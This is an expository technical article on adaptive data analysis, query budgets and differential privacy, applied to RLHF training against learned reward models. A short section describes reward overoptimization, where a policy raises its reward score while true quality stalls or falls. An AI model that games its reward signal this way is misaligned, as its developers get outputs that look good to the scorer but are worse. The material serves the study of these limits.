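# Query counts and white-box gradient access when optimizing against learned reward models

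## Reward models, holdout sets and the adaptive analyst

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers fit reward models to human comparisons of responses, then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics and theoretical computer science, studies how many questions an analyst can answer correctly from a fixed sample of data when each question may depend on earlier answers.

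Reward modeling and adaptive data analysis have separate literatures, but they overlap in one respect. A training run queries a single reward model, trained on one finite set of comparisons, a very large number of times, and each batch of scores steers the next batch of outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in passing in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the resulting shift in a model's outputs resembles the feedback loops of adaptive data analysis.

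### Fitting a score to comparisons

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The question was who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

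Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then looks for the scores that make the $n$ recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the loss

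$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that either is preferred is one half, and the pair adds about 0.69 to the total loss. If the preferred response leads by two points, its predicted chance rises to 88% and the pair adds only 0.13. If the other response leads by two points, the pair adds 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own.

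To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number at the end of the response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this design, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on a fixed dataset, as the standard recipe.

Such a score can be wrong for two reasons. First, annotators make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they judge under time pressure and may reward a confident but false answer. Collecting more labels from the same people under the same conditions would not correct these mistakes. Second, the dataset is a finite sample, and another sample of the same size from the same annotators would have produced a somewhat different reward model. Adaptive data analysis deals only with sampling errors of this second kind.

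### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the model being trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) names the two usual ways of raising the policy's scores.

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy draws $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the response with the highest score. Each prompt therefore requires $N$ reward evaluations, one per response. The method shifts the distribution of outputs surprisingly little. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 nats for a thousand draws.

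Policy-gradient training changes the weights, in a loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The altered policy then writes the next batch. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the direction of the adjustment comes from the identity

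$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The gradient on the right is taken with respect to the policy's parameters. The reward model supplies one number per response, so a developer could run the whole procedure with black-box access, meaning access to the reward model's scores but not its weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early large RLHF systems, adds a limit on the size of each update. Developers also commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, to stop the policy from drifting too far.

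Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues observed it under both best-of-N sampling and policy-gradient training.

Selection is part of the explanation. Suppose every score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting high scores then favors quality and luck equally, and Gao and colleagues show that each additional point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the score but never declines, so a decline needs another explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data, where a reward model can be badly wrong even if it predicts the recorded choices well.

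### Why a holdout set wears out

The same problem arose much earlier in testing predictive models. A practitioner splits the data in two, builds a predictor on one part, the training set, and measures its accuracy on the other, the holdout or test set.

A holdout set is trustworthy when used once because the predictor is independent of it, so its examples serve as fresh draws from the population. With 10,000 holdout examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of measured accuracy missing true accuracy by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. The typical error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of holdout examples. Testing many predictors is nearly as safe if the practitioner fixes all of them in advance. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains that the worst error among $k$ such predictors grows only to the order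 of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

Reusing a holdout set breaks its independence from the model. In a machine learning competition, a team submits a model, sees its score on a hidden test set, and keeps whatever change raised the score. Hardt (2015) observes in *The reusable holdout* that the model then depends on the holdout data, so the classical guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose a test set has 100 items whose yes-or-no labels were set by coin flips, so no predictor can beat 50% on new items. A competitor submits "yes" for every item and notes the score, then makes 100 more submissions, each with a different answer switched to "no". If the score rises by one point, the label for that item is "no". The competitor now knows every label and can score 100% on the next submission, but its accuracy on new items is still 50%. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman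 and colleagues, 2015) describes the general version. If the holder of a dataset answers questions with exact averages, an analyst can reconstruct nearly all of the data by asking a number of questions proportional to the number of data points. A single adaptive question, chosen using that reconstruction, is then enough to get a badly misleading answer.

Real analysts rarely behave like this, and the evidence on how much they overfit is mixed. Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle competitions in which final scores on an unused test set frequently revealed significant overfitting to the reused one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later compared public and final rankings across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Hardt and Recht suggest two reasons for the milder outcome. Competing models tend to make similar predictions,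 which leaves less room for adaptation than the worst case assumes, and researchers publish a new model only when it clearly improves on the old ones.

This reassurance may not carry over well to a training run. Successive versions of a policy do resemble one another, but a policy-gradient algorithm acts on every score it gets, however small the improvement. A new form of the problem arises with AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on the same benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes that the evaluation release only a decision on each change, and that the statistical test account for every possible sequence of decisions.

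### The adaptive analyst model

Dwork and colleagues formulated the reuse problem mathematically. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game between a curator and an analyst. The curator, an algorithm that the papers call the mechanism, holds a sample $S$ of $n$ points drawn independently from a population $P$, which is a probability distribution over possible data points. The analyst wants to learn about $P$ but cannot look at $S$.

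The analyst sends a query $q_1$ and the curator returns an answer $a_1$. The analyst then chooses $q_2$ in the light of $a_1$, and so on up to $q_k$, each query depending in any way at all on the answers so far. The curator succeeds if, with high probability, every answer is accurate to within a tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\big|a_t - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[q_t(x)]\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, k.$$

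An answer is accurate here if it is close to the population value. The curator can compute the sample average, which is often a good answer, but an analyst who has learned enough about $S$ can construct a query for which the sample average is far from the population value. The curator may therefore return something other than the sample average, and most successful designs add random noise. The theory treats the analyst as an adversary so that the guarantee holds in the worst case, which means it also covers a careless student or an optimization algorithm.

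Each query in the basic model is a statistical query, which is a request for the population average of a function $q$ that assigns each data point a value between 0 and 1. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, gives the example of finding what fraction of people are over six feet tall, where $q(x)$ is 1 if person $x$ is over six feet and 0 otherwise. A predictor's accuracy has the same form, with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, so reading a holdout score is a special case of asking a statistical query.

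*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) uses $r$-round adaptivity, a notion between non-adaptive and fully adaptive querying, in which the analyst sends queries in $r$ batches and looks at the answers only between batches. If each reward evaluation counts as a query, best-of-N sampling on a single prompt has one round, because the policy draws all its candidates before any score comes back. Policy-gradient training adds a round each time the policy is updated between batches of scores.

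### Limiting what one data point can reveal

The main tool for building a good curator comes from research on privacy. A randomized algorithm $M$ satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single point, and for any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in O].$$

If ε is small, no single data point can change what an observer sees by much. A common relaxation adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

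A curator might hold the heights of 1,000 people, 150 of whom are over six feet. The exact sample fraction is 0.150, and replacing one person changes it by at most 0.001. The curator adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with an average size of 0.01 and reports the result, say 0.157. Replacing one person changes the probability of any given report by a factor of at most $e^{0.001/0.01} = e^{0.1}$, about 1.105, so the report satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1. The noise reduces accuracy only modestly, since a sample of 1,000 people already has a sampling error of about 0.01.

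Privacy limits overfitting through post-processing, the property that any computation on a private output is equally private if it does not use the original data again. An analyst who knows $S$ only through a private curator's answers performs such a computation when choosing the next query. The choice would have been almost as likely if any one data point had been different, so the query cannot depend closely on the peculiarities of the sample. Dwork and colleagues prove that a query chosen this way has, with high probability, nearly the same average on the sample as in the population. Each further answer weakens privacy at a calculable rate, so the curator can give only a limited number of answers.

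The argument holds only if everything the analyst learns about $S$ comes through the curator. If the analyst obtains the data by another route, the noise in the curator's answers gives no protection.

### Two questions about reward models

The theory of adaptive data analysis gives query budgets, meaning the number of adaptive queries that can be answered to a stated accuracy from $n$ samples. Cohen and colleagues put the limit for computationally efficient curators at roughly $n^2$. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed for $k$ queries to about $\sqrt{k}/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$. Comparing these budgets with the number of reward evaluations in a training run, to see whether training exceeds them, requires care because a reward evaluation returns a fitted network's score for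 one output, whereas a statistical query is for an average over a population.

Many developers have white-box access to the reward model they train against, meaning they have its weights and can compute its gradient at any input, which shows them how to change an output to raise its score. They can also score as many outputs as they like without querying a curator. But the weights were themselves computed from the comparison data, so they can be regarded as a single, very large answer from the curator, and all later optimization as post-processing. Whether the theory then gives a useful guarantee depends on how much that answer revealed about the data.

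## How many adaptive queries a fixed sample can answer

A sample's query budget depends on its size $n$, on the tolerance $\alpha$ and on how the analyst picks the queries. It is largest when the analyst writes down all $k$ queries before anyone looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one sample average misses its population value by more than $\alpha$ is at most $2e^{-2n\alpha^2}$. The chance that at least one of $k$ averages misses is at most $k$ times as large, a step called the union bound. All $k$ answers are therefore within tolerance, with probability at least $1-\beta$, as long as

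$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\beta)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

Since $k$ enters only through its logarithm, a fixed sample can answer very many such queries. With 10,000 samples, a curator can report sample averages for $10^{19}$ of them with less than a 1% chance that any answer is off by more than 0.05.

Adaptive queries break this guarantee. One remedy is to split the sample into $k$ parts and answer each query from a different part. Each part needs about $1/\alpha^2$ points, so a sample of $n$ points can answer only about $\alpha^2 n$ queries.

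### Plain averages and the majority vote

If the curator reports plain averages, using the whole sample for every query is no better in the worst case than splitting it between queries. Another attack on a test set with coin-flip labels shows why. The analyst again looks for a classifier that scores well above 50% on the $n$ test examples.

The analyst first submits $k$ classifiers that guess at random. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 examples. The analyst keeps each classifier that scored above 50% and reverses every prediction of each one that scored below, so that 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The average score is now

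$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt n} \approx \frac12 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}.$$

The last submission is a majority vote of all $k$ classifiers. On any one test example the votes are nearly independent, and each is correct with the probability just given. The number of correct votes has a mean of $k/2 + 0.4k/\sqrt n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt k/2$. By the normal approximation, the majority is right with probability

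$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\,k/\sqrt n}{\sqrt k/2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $n$ = 10,000 and $k$ = 400 this is $\Phi(0.16)$, or 56%. On new examples the vote is right half the time.

When $k$ is small compared with $n$, the excess over 50% is close to $\sqrt{k/n}/\pi$, so it passes $\alpha$ once $k$ reaches about $10\alpha^2 n$. Splitting the sample allows the same number of queries, up to a constant factor. Plain accuracy scores are not much worse than splitting. A score on $n$ examples can take only $n+1$ values, so there are at most $(n+1)^k$ possible sequences of $k$ scores. A union bound over every query the analyst might ask then shows that roughly $k\log(n)/\alpha^2$ examples are enough.

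The attack is barely adaptive, since only the final vote depends on earlier scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, study a refined version that gives more weight to classifiers with better scores. They prove that with $m$ labels instead of two, an analyst needs at least on the order of $m$ times as many queries to overfit by the same amount, as long as the number of queries is small compared with $n/m$. They also attacked ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, using an existing model's predictions to narrow the likely labels. Their best attack overfitted by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 queries, whereas the coin-flip formula gives about 10 points for the same number of queries and images. Preference data lack this protection, because a comparison between two responses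 has only two labels.

### A curator that adds noise

Noise weakens the majority vote by hiding which classifiers scored above 50%. If the curator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to each score, the analyst mistakenly reverses many classifiers that scored above 50%. The average true score after the reversals is then about 50.1% instead of 50.4%, and a vote of 400 classifiers gets about 51.5% on the test set, down from 56%.

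More noise reduces overfitting but makes the answers less accurate. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, well above the natural scatter of the scores, the vote's excess over 50% is about $\sqrt k/(2\pi n s)$. The curator does best when the errors from noise and overfitting are roughly equal, and both are then of order $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $k$ gives a budget of about $n^2\alpha^4$ queries, the square of the budget for plain averages.

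This calculation covers a single attack. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) that a curator who adds noise can answer the same number of queries from any analyst, with $n$ of order $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$. An earlier result by Dwork and colleagues required $\sqrt k/\alpha^{2.5}$. Wang, Lei and Fienberg study a related model in *A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016), where the queries' sample values follow a joint normal distribution. They show that no curator who releases the sample value plus noise can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Their worst-case analyst, like the majority vote, adapts only once.

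### The transfer theorem

Bassily and colleagues derive their budget from a general result that they call a transfer theorem. It concerns a curator with two properties:

- Its answers are all within $\alpha$ of the sample averages, except with probability $\alpha\beta$.
- It satisfies differential privacy with ε = $\alpha$ and δ = $\alpha\beta$, counting all $k$ answers together.

By the theorem, all the answers are then within a constant multiple of $\alpha$ of the *population* averages, except with probability of order $\beta$. The curator cannot see the population, but it can check its answers against the sample, and the theorem extends their accuracy to the population.

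The proof starts with a single query $q$, which a private algorithm outputs after reading the sample. Replacing one sample point $x_i$ with a fresh draw from the population before the algorithm runs hardly changes the distribution of $q$, because the algorithm is private. The original $x_i$ then has no influence on the choice of $q$, so $q(x_i)$ equals the population average in expectation. Applying this to each point shows that the sample average of $q$ differs from its population average by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$ in expectation, which is about $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

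An average guarantee for one query is much weaker than a near-certain guarantee for all $k$. To get the stronger guarantee, the proof uses a hypothetical "monitor" that runs about $1/\beta$ copies of the exchange between curator and analyst, each on a fresh sample. The monitor has access to the population, so it can find the worst answer across all copies and output the corresponding query and the copy's number. If each copy contains a bad answer with probability at least $\beta$, the monitor finds one with constant probability. Changing one data point affects only one copy, and choosing the worst query is post-processing, so the monitor is as private as the curator. A private algorithm that regularly finds queries with a large gap between sample and population would contradict the one-query result, so the curator must give bad answers with probability less than $\beta$.

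The limit on the number of queries follows from how privacy loss accumulates. If each answer is private with parameter $\varepsilon_0$, then $k$ answers together have a parameter of about $\varepsilon_0\sqrt k$. Keeping the total at $\varepsilon$ takes noise of about $\sqrt k/(n\varepsilon)$ in each answer. The transfer theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be about $\alpha$, and the noise must also be at most $\alpha$, so $\sqrt k/(n\alpha) \le \alpha$, which gives $n \ge \sqrt k/\alpha^2$.

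Besides statistical queries, the theorem covers any quantity that changes by at most $1/n$ when one data point changes, such as the lowest error that any decision tree of a given size achieves on the sample. Bassily and colleagues extend it to requests for the parameters that minimize a loss, as in model fitting. For convex losses with $d$ parameters, the required sample size grows to about $\sqrt{dk}/\alpha^2$.

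### Answering exponentially many queries

A curator with unlimited computing time can go far beyond $n^2$ queries, provided it knows the finite set $\mathcal X$ of possible data points. It keeps its own estimate of the whole population, in the form of a probability for every element of $\mathcal X$, and answers queries from that estimate. For each query it checks privately whether the estimate agrees with the sample. If so, the answer costs almost no privacy. If not, the curator shifts probability toward the elements that would correct the error. The number of corrections has a limit that does not depend on the number of queries, because each one brings the estimate closer to the data. With this method, known as private multiplicative weights, Bassily and colleagues need about

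$$n \approx \frac{\sqrt{\log|\mathcal X|}\,\log k}{\alpha^3}$$

samples, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with $n$.

The drawback is the running time, which grows at least in proportion to the size of $\mathcal X$. If 100 yes-or-no attributes describe each data point, $\mathcal X$ has about $10^{30}$ elements, and the curator has to go through all of them for every query. If each data point is a prompt with two written responses, $\mathcal X$ is vastly larger.

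Limiting the rounds of adaptivity is a less demanding way to get a large query budget. Dwork and colleagues give an efficient curator that needs about $r\log(k)/\alpha^2$ samples to answer $k$ queries in $r$ rounds, even without information about where each round begins and ends. The curator uses up its allowance only when adaptivity causes overfitting, an idea that also underlies the Thresholdout holdout algorithm. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* points out that an analyst who knows the number of rounds in advance can calculate an upper bound on the error before using the data. At a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.05$, though, each round requires at least 400 samples, so a policy that changes after every batch of scores would soon exhaust a typical dataset.

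### Lower bounds

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no computationally efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive queries from a sample of size $n$. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowers this limit to order $n^2$, which matches what adding noise to the answers achieves at a fixed error tolerance.

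In both proofs the analyst knows the population exactly but not which points are in the sample. It uses the curator's answers to identify the sample points, then asks a query on which they are unrepresentative. A simple example is a function equal to 1 on the sample points and 0 elsewhere, which averages 1 on the sample and close to 0 on the population. Real analysts ask questions because they do not know the population. The lower bounds therefore limit what a curator can promise to every possible analyst, and an ordinary analyst may well get accurate answers to many more queries.

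The analyst identifies the sample points with a fingerprinting code, which was invented to catch film pirates. A distributor hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy of a film. Pirates can mix their copies, but wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the pirated version must carry it too. A well-designed code lets the distributor trace a pirated version to at least one pirate. In the proofs, the possible data points are the customers, the sample points are the pirates, and the curator's answers are the pirated film. Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers one sample point with about $n^2$ queries, drops it from later queries and repeats this about $n$ times, for a total of about $n^3$ queries. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code, in which the distributor keeps releasing episodes and cuts off each pirate once discovered. This code exposes all the pirates within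 order $n^2$ steps.

The comparison with pirates works only if the curator sees each query's values only at the points in its own sample. A curator that reads the query's full definition might learn something about the population from it. The proofs prevent this by including a secret key in every possible data point. The analyst encrypts the query's value at each point with that point's key, so the curator can decrypt only the values at points in its sample. This step assumes that the curator is computationally efficient and that one-way functions exist. Much of cryptography relies on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

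Some versions need no cryptographic assumption. Hardt and Ullman call a curator "natural" if its answers depend only on a query's values on its own sample. Any curator that reports sample averages, with or without noise, is natural, and their attack defeats such curators. For data points with on the order of $n^2$ binary attributes, Steinke and Ullman prove that even a curator with unlimited computing power fails after order $n^2$ queries. Each data point can then hold a separate secret bit for every query, which makes the encryption unbreakable. Hardt and Ullman give genetic studies as a real example, with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. If there are instead many more samples than possible data points, the sample closely matches the population and every query can be answered accurately.

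Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, studied the limits of the slow algorithms. They showed that a curator whose answers stay close to both the sample average and the population average needs about $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal X|}\,\log(k)/\alpha^3$ samples, which matches private multiplicative weights up to a factor of $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a curator that has to be accurate only on the population, they proved a lower bound that is smaller by a factor of $1/\alpha$, and they left open whether such a curator actually needs fewer samples.

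### Reweighting the sample

Gribelyuk and colleagues showed in November 2026 that it can, using a curator whose answers may differ noticeably from the sample averages. The proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The transfer theorem requires ε to be as small as $\alpha$, because the sample average of a query chosen from private answers can be off by about ε. Gribelyuk and colleagues let ε be much larger and correct the resulting bias. They prove that the sample points can be given nearly equal weights that make the weighted average accurate for every query the analyst asked. Intuitively, adaptive querying makes some points count too much and others too little, and privacy keeps these distortions small enough for mild reweighting to undo them.

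The curator does not know these weights, so it must learn them. It divides the sample into blocks, answers queries from one block and uses a second block to check the answers. When the two blocks give answers that differ by more than a threshold, the curator adjusts the weights to bring the answers closer together. Each adjustment makes measurable progress toward the accurate weights, so the number of adjustments is limited regardless of how many queries the analyst asks.

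Repeated checking also makes the second block less reliable, so a third block checks the second, and so on along a chain of about $\log(1/\alpha)$ blocks. The limit on adjustments falls by a factor of four from each block to the next, leaving only a few for the last. The last block keeps equal weights throughout and serves as a fixed reference for the others. Only the first block releases answers, and because its ε no longer has to shrink with $\alpha$, it needs about $\sqrt k/\alpha$ samples instead of $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$. The remaining blocks need about $1/\alpha^2$ samples in total. The query budget rises to about $n^2\alpha^2$ once $n$ is well above $1/\alpha^2$, which nearly matches the lower bound. For a known finite $\mathcal X$, a slow version needs about $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal X|}/\alpha^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

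The table gives the budgets at a tolerance of 0.05. The adaptive rows leave out constants and logarithms.

| Queries and curator | Samples needed | Budget, $n$ = 10,000 | Budget, $n$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | $\log(k)/\alpha^2$ | over $10^{19}$ | over $10^{214}$ |
| Adaptive, plain averages | $k/\alpha^2$ | 25 | 250 |
| Adaptive, averages plus noise | $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ | 625 | 62,500 |
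| Adaptive, reweighted sample | $\sqrt k/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ | 250,000 | 25 million |

The adaptive figures show how budgets grow, but they are not guarantees for a dataset of that size. The full transfer theorem requires ε to be at most $\alpha/64$ and the answers to be within $\alpha/8$ of the sample averages. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.05, a single answer with Laplace noise would need noise averaging 0.128 to be private enough, but the permitted error is only about 0.006. Taken literally, the theorem does not cover even one query. These constants come from the method of proof, and no known attack does nearly as much damage as they allow for.

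A quadratic query budget requires randomness when the analyst has unlimited computing power. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an analyst needs about $n\log n$ queries to defeat any deterministic curator. The analyst can simulate the curator on every possible sample and look for a query for which any answer rules out a constant fraction of the remaining samples. Repeating this soon leaves only the true sample. A curator with $b$ random bits can withstand at most about $n\log n + b$ queries, so a budget near $n^2$ takes on the order of $n^2$ random bits. Against an analyst with limited computing power, a deterministic curator can extract a few random bits from the sample and stretch them with a pseudorandom generator, which restores the quadratic budget.

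All of these budgets assume that the sample points are independent draws. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) describes adaptive analysis of correlated data as much less well understood. In an extreme case, the sample is all zeros or all ones, each with probability one half. The sample average is then always 0.5 from its expected value, so even a single query chosen in advance gets an inaccurate answer.

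### Analysts that are not adversaries

The usual objection to these budgets is that real analysts do not try to overfit. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, turn the objection into mathematics by modeling what an analyst remembers. The analyst has an internal state $h_t$, updates it with each answer and chooses the next query from it:

$$h_t = \psi_t(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = f_t(h_t).$$

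Zrnic and Hardt study two restrictions on the analyst's state. Both restrictions fall between an unrestricted state, which can store every past answer and so allows full adaptivity, and a state that never changes, which makes the queries non-adaptive.

A *progressive* analyst gradually forgets. For some $\lambda$ below 1, each update shrinks the distance between any two possible states to at most $\lambda$ times what it was, so old answers fade. An efficient curator can then answer $t$ rounds of queries, with $d$ values in each answer, to within an error of about

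$$\sqrt{\frac{K(\lambda)\,d\,\log t}{n}}, \qquad K(\lambda) \approx \frac{\log(1/(1-\lambda))}{\log(1/\lambda)}.$$

$K(\lambda)$ is effectively the number of rounds the analyst remembers, about 22 for $\lambda$ = 0.9 and about 460 for $\lambda$ = 0.99. For a fixed $\lambda$, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, almost as if the analyst had chosen the queries in advance.

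A *conservative* analyst instead gives most weight to early answers. The influence of each new answer shrinks by a constant factor $\eta$ per round, and the error is about $(K d\log t)^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, with $K$ of order $1/\log(1/\eta)$. Both proofs compare the analyst with a truncated version that sees only a fixed number of answers. Zrnic and Hardt assume that the analyst's state has finite precision, as it does in a computer, so the two versions reach exactly the same state once the ignored answers have little enough influence.

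Zrnic and Hardt show that their definitions cover gradient descent in several settings, and they offer this as an explanation of why it overfits less than its adaptivity would suggest. In an update of the form $h_{t+1} = (1-c)h_t - s\,a_t$, where $a_t$ is the gradient, $s$ is the step size and $c$ is a weight-decay rate, the analyst is progressive with $\lambda = 1-c$. Without weight decay, $\lambda = 1$ and the influence of earlier gradients does not fade. Shrinking the step size by a constant factor each round makes the analyst conservative instead.

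Policy training fits these definitions only loosely. The policy's weights are its memory, and training is supposed to accumulate information from the scores. If weight decay removes one part in 100,000 at each update, $K(\lambda)$ is about 1.15 million, so the result would help only in runs much longer than a million updates. A KL penalty also pulls the policy back toward its starting point, which resembles forgetting. But the proof requires every update to bring *all* pairs of possible states closer together, which isn't guaranteed for a large neural network. A policy optimizer may still overfit far less than an adversary would, but Zrnic and Hardt's theorems do not establish a larger query budget for it.

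## The reusable holdout and its overfitting budget

A curator that adds noise to every answer incurs privacy loss on every query, including the many harmless ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reduces this loss. It hides a holdout set from the analyst and uses it only to check answers from a training set the analyst can explore freely. When the two sets agree on a query, the check adds almost no privacy loss. Each reported disagreement uses up one unit of an overfitting budget $B$, and the algorithm stops answering after $B$ disagreements.

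### How Thresholdout answers a query

The analyst receives the training set $S_t$ in full and may do anything with it. The curator keeps the holdout set $S_h$, which has $n$ points, and fixes a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and the budget $B$. Let Lap($b$) stand for Laplace noise of average size $b$.

1. Before the first query, the curator draws $\gamma$ from Lap($2\sigma$) and sets a noisy threshold $\hat T = T + \gamma$.
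2. The analyst submits a statistical query $\phi$. If the budget has run out, the curator refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise the curator computes the average of $\phi$ on each set, draws fresh noise $\eta$ from Lap($4\sigma$), and tests whether the two averages differ by more than $\hat T + \eta$.
4. If they do not, the curator returns the training average and leaves the budget alone.
5. If they do, the curator returns the *holdout* average plus noise from Lap($\sigma$), reduces $B$ by one and draws a new $\gamma$ for the threshold.

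Suppose the threshold $T$ is 0.04 and a classifier is right on 56% of the training set and 54% of the holdout set. The gap of 0.02 is below the threshold, so the analyst gets 56% as the answer. A second classifier is right on 63% of the training set but only 50% of the holdout set. This gap of 0.13 is above the threshold, so the analyst gets an answer close to 50%, and the budget falls by one.

The analyst has access to the training set, so they could have computed the 56% answer alone. From that answer they learn only that the classifier passed the check, which someone who was not overfitting would have expected. The correction to 50%, however, contains information about the holdout set that the analyst could not have guessed.

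The training set only supplies a candidate answer, and Dwork and colleagues note that their theorem holds for candidates from any other source. They also describe a one-sided version that reduces the budget only when the training average is too high, which suits an analyst who worries about overestimating accuracy but not about underestimating it.

### Many queries, few disagreements

Each disagreement adds $2/(\sigma n)$ to the privacy loss, half from the threshold test and half from the noisy answer. Thresholdout therefore satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2B/(\sigma n)$. The total number of queries $m$ affects $\varepsilon$ only through $\sigma$, because the curator draws new noise for every query and $\sigma$ has to be small enough that none of the $m$ draws spoils an answer. Large Laplace draws are exponentially rare, so $\sigma$ needs to shrink only in proportion to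 $1/\log m$.

Theorem 25 of Dwork and colleagues turns this into a guarantee. Let $\tau$ be the error that the analyst will tolerate and $\beta$ the permitted chance of failure. The curator sets

$$T = \frac{3\tau}{4}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\tau}{96\ln(4m/\beta)}.$$

Say that a query overfits if its training average is more than $\tau/2$ from the population average. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer that Thresholdout gives before $B$ queries have overfitted is within $\tau$ of the population average, provided that

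$$n \;\ge\; \min\left\{\frac{1536\,B\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2},\;\; \frac{61{,}440\,\ln(4m/\beta)\sqrt{B\ln(16m/(\tau\beta))}}{\tau^2}\right\}.$$

Both expressions grow only with the logarithm of $m$ (apart from a smaller logarithmic factor in the second), so for a fixed $B$ the number of queries can be exponential in $n$. Raising $B$ requires far more data. In the second expression $n$ grows with $\sqrt B$, so $B$ has to stay below about $n^2$, or more precisely below $n^2\tau^4$ up to logarithms. This is the same rate as for a curator that adds noise to every answer, so an analyst whose every query overfits gains nothing from the open training set.

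The proof divides the tolerance $\tau$ among the possible errors. The threshold takes up $3\tau/4$ and the noise $\tau/8$, which leaves $\tau/8$ for the gap between the holdout set and the population. The same division ensures that the budget falls only for queries that really overfit. A reported disagreement implies that the training average is off by at least

$$\frac{3\tau}{4} - \frac{\tau}{24} - \frac{\tau}{12} - \frac{\tau}{8} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

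### The constants

The figure 1,536 comes from the last $\tau/8$. The holdout average of a query chosen from private answers can be off by about $\varepsilon$, so the proof requires $2B/(\sigma n) \le \tau/8$, or $n \ge 16B/(\sigma\tau)$. Substituting the value of $\sigma$ gives $16 \times 96 = 1536$.

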